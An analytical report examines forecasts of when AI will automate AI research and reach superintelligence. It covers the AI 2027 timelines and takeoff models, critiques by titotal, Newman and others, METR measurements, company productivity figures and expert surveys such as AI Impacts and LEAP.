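The date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the length of the first doubling and the rate at which later doublings shorten. The starting horizon only scales the curve, so a curve that starts at one second reaches infinity on the same day as one that starts at 16 hours.

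If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the supplement's median, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, even without any help from automated research. The next table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to Lifland's median requirement of 10 work-years, and to the 1,200 years at the top of his range, at different rates of shortening. The supplement used only the 10% rate.

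| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to 10 work-years | Months to 1,200 work-years | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | 104 | Never |
| 5% | 51 | 63 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 41 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

Raising the requirement from 10 to 1,200 work-years adds 31 months at a constant rate, but only four months with 10% shortening. A forecaster who adopts the shortening curve therefore doesn't need to know much about what a superhuman coder requires or how capable AI is today. The forecast depends almost entirely on the shortening rate, which no one had measured directly.

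### The sloth and the physicist

Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, found this by lowering the starting point in the project's program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the extra doublings would have added more than 13 years. Kokotajlo and colleagues summarise his objection as being that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become AGI within a few years.

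They admitted implementing the curve in a quick-and-dirty way, but said it was never meant for arbitrary starting points. In their view, a sloth's progress wouldn't be superexponential, because their argument for the curve concerns general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. They think an AI that can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. They also pointed out that the curve has much less influence on benchmarks-and-gaps.

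This is a reasonable answer to the sloth objection, but the curve still needs evidence in the range where they use it. Two months after publication, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that there was very little. The recent speed-up in METR's data could be noise, a one-off gain from new training methods, or a move to a faster but still constant rate. None of these would imply that doubling times will keep shrinking. Long tasks might also be harder for AI to learn than short ones, because there are fewer examples to train on.

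titotal also criticised the missing uncertainty. The program drew most of its inputs from ranges, but fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes and the shortening rate at exactly 10%. The second omission is more serious, since moving the rate from 5% to 15% brings Lifland's central case forward by almost two years. A graph on the *AI 2027* website used 15%, although the program used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the program hadn't produced the graph, which the team had meant as a rough illustration.

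Titotal's third criticism was that the program's median superexponential curve, when run backwards, matched METR's historical data badly once it included the effects of AI-assisted research. The "exponential" case included those effects too, so it wasn't really exponential. Titotal calculated that the program implied AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

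Curves that fit METR's data about equally well can give very different forecasts. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the data and found almost no difference in fit. One was the type used in the supplement, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the last, and it reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. METR chose a plain exponential after finding that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. That comparison doesn't rule out milder kinds of acceleration, and a dozen or so models are too few data points to choose between these curves.

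Benchmarks-and-gaps had a different fault. The supplement presented a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, with an assumed maximum of 2.0, but the program instead used Lifland and Jurkovic's own ranges for when AI would match the best humans. They had disclosed these ranges, but a reader could easily think that the curve had produced the forecast. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the fit implied that AI had nearly reached it. Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected that fit because known solutions score 1.0, well above its maximum, but they conceded that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't have been in the model at all. It was left over from a version they built before METR published its time horizons.

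They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and withdrew one of their arguments for the curve, that the delay between building and releasing AI models had been shrinking. As titotal had shown, a shrinking delay makes recent progress look faster than it was. They still considered their model the least bad one available. They argued that there isn't enough data to settle many of the relevant factors, and that leaving a factor out is also a guess about its size. Even if horizons had no built-in acceleration, the rest of the model would give more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

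Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, crediting Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. The revision made superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons, with only a 25% chance that it was present from the start, and gave the shortening rate its own range. The changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. In the first method, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research added the most, at 13 months. Changes to the most disputed features added less, with about five months from the later start to superexponential growth and about one from the uncertain shortening rate.

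titotal didn't think the new version was better justified, since about 90% of its simulated futures would eventually become superexponential without any help from automated research. Lifland replied that the argument gets stronger as horizons get longer. Going from 100 to 1,000 years, he thought, is probably much easier than going from 1 day to 10. That is plausible, but nobody can check it against METR's tasks, the longest of which takes about 30 hours.

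In notes added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported further mistakes, including a bug that had exaggerated the help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives and made the median about nine months too early. By then the group had built a replacement, the AI Futures Model.

There is now better evidence that progress can accelerate, although it doesn't show that this curve is right. In November 2026, METR reported on a review of Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. This supports the part of the supplement in which AI helps to build AI, but it is only weak evidence on whether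 long tasks become easier to master.

Some of the acceleration shows up only in unreleased models. Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump with no lasting change in speed. Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement.

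### How much the story depended on the model

Oliver Habryka, who had followed *AI 2027* through many drafts, thought the supplement's fragility mattered very little to the scenario. He considered the supplement a rough check that the premise wasn't absurd, and believed almost nobody involved had formed their beliefs by fitting graphs. He was speaking for himself, not for the team.

Kokotajlo thought this was partly right but understated the role of the modelling. His original median of 2027 was based on arguments about training AI to work on long tasks and on a crude early version of benchmarks-and-gaps. The team then worked on the scenario and the supplements in parallel. He moved to 2028 because of the later modelling and some new evidence, and he said they would have rewritten the story if the modelling had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland estimated that the timelines model had received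 about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

So a flaw in the program removes some of the story's apparent support but doesn't refute it. The authors' intuitions had supplied many of the inputs, so the graphs and simulations weren't the independent check on those intuitions that a reader could reasonably take them for. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote in a December 2025 disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". A reader who trusts the authors' judgement may still take 2027 seriously, but the supplement is weak evidence for anyone who doesn't.

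### From test tasks to real work

Both methods also require an estimate of how success on tests translates into success at a job. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored automatically. An engineer at an AI company often has to work out what needs doing, consult other people, and make changes that won't cause problems six months later.

Kwa and colleagues looked for this gap in their own data by scoring their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The researchers also ran a test using real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models succeeded as often as one would predict from the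 contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a new hire than by an experienced employee.

METR later found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. It also found similar exponential trends outside software, but with time horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

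Reliability is another part of the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Even 80% may be too low a standard. Shortly after *AI 2027* came out, Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, argued to Lifland that an AI that fails one time in five would be shockingly unreliable for anything fully autonomous. He said some of the work in the scenario, such as cyberwarfare, needs at least 99% reliability.

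He also expected AI to lack knowledge that only leading researchers or specialist companies have, and that they would have good reason to ration. He raised both points after Lifland told him that the timelines forecast already estimates the size of the gaps between benchmarks and the real world, and that it was fair to think they would take longer to cross. Lifland's reliability figure was indeed a guess. Lifland chose 80% partly because METR had published data for it. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

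Researchers can avoid pass marks by measuring how much useful work AI does for the money. METR tried this in 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a highly optimised entry. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models made no real progress. METR's figure for human costs is very uncertain, and further gains were hard to find because people had already made dozens of improvements. But the work is close to what AI companies want to automate, and the gains were much smaller than time horizons of many hours might suggest.

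Data from inside AI companies may be a better test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either projection implied.

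Lifland had already assumed that AI would need a 10-year horizon on METR's tasks to do six-month projects at work, a factor of 20. If real work lags by a constant factor of that size, closing the gap takes a little over four extra doublings, or about 17 months at four months each. But if the real-work horizon is also growing more slowly, no fixed allowance is enough, and each year of extrapolation makes the forecast more premature. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, particularly when the horizon on METR's tasks would double only about once in that time.

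## Modelling how automated research speeds up AI progress

Even with a reliable date for the superhuman coder, the time from there to superintelligence needs its own forecast. *AI 2027* allows nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) put the median at about a year in *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement behind that part of the story, assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The upper end of their 80% range falls after 2100. Their median is short because they expect AI to be doing most of the research by then.

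### Dividing human time by a multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland start by imagining that a company has just built a superhuman coder but can't use it. Its human researchers have to reach the next milestone through better algorithms and data alone, with a fixed headcount, a fixed supply of chips and no training run larger than the last one. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years this would take, then divide by the AI R&D progress multiplier.

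The multiplier rises as the AI improves, so their program raises it smoothly from one milestone's value to the next. If humans alone would need H years, and the multiplier grows exponentially from a to b as the work proceeds, the calendar time is

time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, H is 19 years, a is 25 and b is 250, which gives 0.3 years. The table shows the medians for each gap, with 80% ranges in brackets.

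| From | To | Humans alone | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

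(The group's summary of the scenario gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 4, but the supplement uses 5.)

None of the human-only times comes from a measured trend. To estimate the four years from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, the authors weighed several cases. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, it might need only some new training exercises (two years), exercises that take much more computing power (five years), or a scientific advance (also five years). Their main historical guide was game-playing AI, where a decade of work had overcome similar obstacles.

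The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns, in which each doubling of the total research done so far improves AI's research ability by the same factor. The authors guessed that matching an AI company's median researcher would take 10 years' worth of research and that matching its best would take another five, a step that multiplies the total by 1.5. They define the superintelligent researcher as two such steps above the best human, so the total has to grow by 1.5 × 1.5, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more. If the step from the median researcher to the best took 10 years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19.

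The 95-year figure comes from extending this rule again. By then, small differences in the inputs have compounded so much that the range reaches a million years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves thought was probably too high. FutureSearch's forecasters expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with about seven months for the first gap in the table and a year for the next.

### Where the multipliers came from

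The superhuman coder's multiplier is a guess that Kokotajlo and Lifland made by combining smaller guesses. They assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. They then listed ways that faster coding could get more out of the same chips. A company could concentrate its computing power on the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste a run (1.2 to 2), and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). They multiplied these factors, with a deduction for the blind spots that copies of one AI would share, and got 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

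A similar list for the superhuman AI researcher gave 417. This felt too high to the forecasters, so they used other methods, though they acknowledged that the result was also a reason to lower the coder's figure.

They had some survey evidence for the researcher. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research at their company would go if everyone were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, while the authors had expected 4. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25 times.

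They used the 6.25 in two calculations. One begins by making every researcher 30 times faster. Each researcher would then have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, so the authors needed to estimate how much a shortage of compute slows research. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had given a median estimate of 60% of normal speed with a tenth of their compute. The authors lowered this to 40%, reasoning that research at leading companies depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8. Without the reduction from 60% to 40%, it would have given 14.) They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5, the square root of 6.25, for making everyone as good as the best. After allowing for the lack of diversity, they reached an overall multiplier of 26.

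The other calculation uses an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how fast progress would be with 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert overall progress into algorithmic progress, multiplied the result by the same 2.5, and got 24.

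They found the agreement between 26 and 24 surprising and settled on 25. But both calculations include the 2.5 from their eight friends, along with adjustments they chose themselves, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

The authors extrapolated the higher multipliers from the survey, beyond the human range. Two jumps of 3.25 multiply 25 by about 10, giving 250, and the authors then chose another factor of 8 to reach 2,000. If their friends had answered 2 for research taste, the same steps would have given 100 instead of 250, and an answer of 5 would have given 625. The program treats the multipliers as exact, so even its wide ranges for calendar time leave out this uncertainty. Halving all the multipliers would double every calendar time.

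### Amdahl's law

Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded the company behind the forerunner of Google Docs, objects in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that speed-ups this large require nearly every part of the work to go faster. The law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, covers a job in which a share p becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

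However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). If 5% of AI research can't go any faster, research as a whole can go at most 20 times faster. A 250-fold gain is possible only if that share is below 0.4%, and a 2,000-fold gain only if it is below 0.05%. Newman points out that AI research also includes jobs such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and expects some of them to be hard to automate.

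The next table applies such limits to the supplement's median human-only times. The multiplier rises as the authors assumed until it reaches the limit, then stays there.

| Share of research that can't go faster | Largest multiplier | Superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 10 months |
| 0.4% | 250 | 13 months |
| 1% | 100 | 20 months |
| 5% | 20 | 6 years |
| 20% | 5 | 24 years |

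So a 1% bottleneck would double the length of the takeoff, but the takeoff would still be fast. With a 5% bottleneck, it would take more than a few years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. If researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI can't help with that, the formula limits the speedup to a factor of 2. But if AI chooses experiments that are three times as informative, progress could still triple, because researchers would need fewer experiments to make the same progress. Newman replied that progress isn't simply the product of two factors, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

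Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a different answer in the comments on Newman's post. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the best human researcher's whole job 30 times faster, including the parts that are hardest for AI. If 1% of the work goes only 30 times faster and the rest takes no time, the limit on the overall speedup is 3,000 times, not the 100 times it would be if that 1% stayed at human speed. Tasks that AI can't yet do would delay the milestone, so they belong in the estimate of human-only years.

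Newman accepted that he had misunderstood the milestones, but then questioned how long it would take to build an AI that met such a demanding definition. This doubt is reasonable, since the four-year estimate has to cover every awkward task the definition includes. Greenblatt himself thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance he expected a slower takeoff than the one forecast in the supplement.

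His answer is also weaker for the superhuman coder, which by definition can't do the whole job. If coding becomes 100 times faster and nothing else changes, the formula gives a fivefold gain only if coding makes up 81% of the work. The supplement reaches a fivefold gain by assuming that companies will reorganise their research around code that takes little time to write.

### Can better judgement replace computing power?

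Greenblatt agreed that computing power could be a serious bottleneck. An experiment doesn't finish sooner because the researcher thinks faster. To speed up research with a fixed number of chips, a company has to choose better experiments, waste fewer of them or make them smaller. He thought that much better research taste and perfect implementation could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. He reasoned that the median employee at an AI company is probably 10 times worse at using compute than the best one, and that two more gaps of that size would multiply to 100.

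The supplement's survey estimated the gap in research taste at 3.25, and two such gaps multiplied together give only about 10. So two informed guesses about current employees lead to a tenfold difference in what a superintelligent researcher could do with the same chips. The guesses may also be too high, because colleagues can mistake luck, or priority access to the company's chips, for good judgement.

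Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at choosing experiments. They argue that researchers differ widely, with no sign of the differences levelling off at the top, and that the best are unlikely to be near the limit. They call this reasoning "highly speculative".

Tom Davidson, who published an early formal model of takeoff in 2023, also disagrees with them about how quickly returns diminish. The disagreement is over r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Once AI does the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and peters out if it is below. The supplement's central guesses imply an r of 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, thought r was probably near or below 1 after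 accounting for compute and data.

Davidson mainly looked at how much less compute newer algorithms need to match older results. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses abilities the older algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. They have a point, but they acknowledge that such gains are harder to measure, so their higher figure depends more on judgement than his.

### The AI Futures Model

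In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both the timelines and the takeoff supplements with a single simulation. It calculates the pace of progress from research effort instead of assigning a multiplier to each milestone. Research effort is the product of research taste and the rate at which the company can run experiments. That rate depends on both coding labour and compute, so extra coding labour helps less and less when compute is scarce. The company's compute can also grow during the takeoff, whereas the old supplement held it fixed.

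The simulation has three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires the research taste of the best human, and finally improves itself without useful human help. During the second stage, AIs replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and then faster.

If S is the efficiency of the company's software and R is its research effort, the growth rate of S is R/S^β, where β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If the rate of experiments stays constant and taste improves in proportion to S^k, the growth rate is proportional to S^(k − β). If k exceeds β by 0.2, progress becomes about 15% faster each time S doubles. If k falls short of β by 0.2, it becomes about 13% slower. The model's term for the accelerating case is a "taste-only singularity", because improvements in taste can drive it without extra chips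 or coding. When taste improves too slowly for that, the intelligence explosion can stall until the company gets more compute.

The group's median date for full coding automation became roughly three to five years later, largely because AI speeds up research less before that point in the new model. Takeoff also looks slower. With Lifland's settings, the simulation gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% because the model omits automated chip production and the option of shifting to research that needs less compute. The old supplement put the chance of a takeoff within a year at almost 50%, but it assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the comparison isn't exact.

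Kokotajlo considers this the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts it less for takeoff than for timelines because so few people have studied the subject. Many of its settings are still intuitive guesses.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests the 33-parameter model by cutting it to eight parameters and leaving out full coding automation and superhuman research taste. If compute and algorithms keep growing at current rates, the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most runs, research output rises 300 to 3,000 times by 2035. Very large gains therefore don't depend on the omitted features, which drive the larger model's fastest scenarios. But the simpler model borrows its basic structure from the larger one, so a mistake in that structure would affect both.

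### What AI companies reported in 2026

Companies have since published figures on how much of their own work AI does. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes several more figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and staff estimated their own productivity gain at roughly fourfold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

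None of these figures is a progress multiplier. More lines of code don't necessarily mean more research results, and people may be poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a fourfold gain in labour wouldn't make research four times faster if compute stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of building a model. If labour has that weight in research, fourfold labour multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

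METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. This finding is more useful because it is based on results. It makes a multiplier well above 1 plausible before coding is fully automated, but a doubling is far below a multiplier of 25 or 250.

There is also a little evidence that AI research taste is improving. Anthropic compared its AI's research decisions with those of human researchers, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But a win rate doesn't show how much better the AI's choices were, which the AI Futures Model needs.

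### Is the feedback strong enough?

Nine economists and AI researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR tried to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much AI improves with better algorithms, and how much research effort grows with better AI.

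They set the effect of research effort on algorithmic efficiency at 1, meaning that tripling effort triples efficiency, because both have been roughly tripling each year. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

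The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported were real and applied to all research, it would amount to 9% per point. Seven points would then multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to rise as AI takes over more of the work.

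The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. With the lower productivity gains from METR's survey, the loop would fall back below the threshold. For now, the calculation is better for identifying what to measure than for ruling out an explosion. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the estimates very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

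Even a loop that passes the threshold can stall later. Suppose training an AI involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if that one becomes free, the total cost only halves, which is Amdahl's law again. AI might also become very good at problems with answers that are easy to check, including many in AI research, without improving as much at other work. The superintelligence in *AI 2027* would require broader improvement.

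Some algorithmic advances seem to help mainly in larger training runs. If most do, that is a more serious problem for the supplement, because better algorithms will yield little until the company has enough chips for those runs. The supplement's thought experiment has researchers reach superintelligence without a larger run, which might then be impossible.

More chips could loosen that constraint. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the money that better AI earns and the further research it pays for. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, so whether Newman's objection holds depends partly on how quickly the share of work that AI can't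 do shrinks.

AI companies could measure how far labour can replace compute. An earlier attempt to infer this from prices and spending was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

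## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Kokotajlo and Lifland based part of their takeoff model on answers from eight friends. In expert elicitation, a more formal version of this method, researchers choose people for their knowledge, ask them all the same questions, and combine the answers into probabilities. The largest surveys put human-level AI decades later than *AI 2027* does, but their dates depend heavily on who answers and on the exact question.

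### From individual answers to a pooled forecast

Organisers first have to decide who counts as an expert. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which contacts people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. This rule stops the organisers from favouring people who agree with them. But Portfolio's account of the latest survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), notes that researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at these venues.

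For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, so including more of them in a survey may make its forecast dates later. The company researchers probably know more about the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

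A single year from each person would hide how unsure they are, so AI Impacts asks for three points on a curve. Half the respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The other half give its chance of arriving within, usually, 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a curve that allows for a long tail of late dates, to each person's three points. Then they average the curves:

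P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's chance of arrival by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The following figures are invented.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Researcher C | 2% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Pooled | 21% | 38% | 50% | 80% |

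The pooled median is 2050. Averaging the three researchers' own medians would give 2060, and that average would jump to 2193 if C's median were 2500. The pooled probability for 2050 is much more stable, and would fall only from 50% to 47% even if C's were zero. However, a pooled curve mixes each researcher's uncertainty with the disagreement between them. The pooled 21% chance by 2030 comes mostly from A, and none of the three gave that estimate.

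Some methods let participants influence each other. In a Delphi study, participants see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a 2025 Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a four-month tournament for 169 forecasters. It rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the Institute. Discussion can correct factual mistakes, but it can also lead people to copy whoever sounds most confident.

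### What published AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. It had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Respondents answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't release it until September 2026, when it announced the survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table shows the year by which the pooled chance of each milestone reaches 50%, using Portfolio's figures for the fourth survey.

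| Survey | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first milestone, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second requires machines that could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first, but respondents in 2023 forecast it 69 years later.

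Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of the jobs that are hardest to automate.

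Some respondents may also have considered how long businesses would take to adopt the machines, although they were told in both questions to consider only feasibility. Even specialists can make this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, at about 2040. Those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away, at about 2057. AI Impacts combined the two groups to get 2047.

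The surveys are better at showing change, because their questions have stayed nearly the same. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in the latest survey. The biggest shift, between 2022 and 2023, is hard to explain, because that date moved 13 years earlier while the dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents' long-range forecasts seem only loosely tied to what they expect in the next few years.

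*AI 2027* is outside the typical researcher's expectations, but by less than the 50% dates suggest. The 2023 respondents collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. They were doubtful about a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, where the last steps to superintelligence take a few months. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of machines reaching that level, and a 60% chance within 30 years. But the median respondent also gave about even odds that the basic argument for an intelligence explosion is correct, with AI making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

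Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey, and 10% replied to the next one. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. She and her colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, and that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate. This is fairly reassuring, but the views of the other 85% are still unknown. If they would have put the chance of such AI by 2047 at 30% instead of 50%, the figure for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be 33%.

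### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same people over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. It also surveys the general public for comparison. When the Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means an impact comparable to that of electricity. The Institute compared answers from the same people, so a change in membership can't explain the rise.

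The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts for AGI. To qualify as AGI, a commercial AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

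Those years leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100. With that included, the experts' forecast becomes a roughly 40% chance that the panel will agree by 2050, with a median in the late 2050s. The question is also about a vote, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will dispute it until 2040 should answer 2040.

Researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22% said it already did, while 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll was small, and its definition of AGI was looser than LEAP's.

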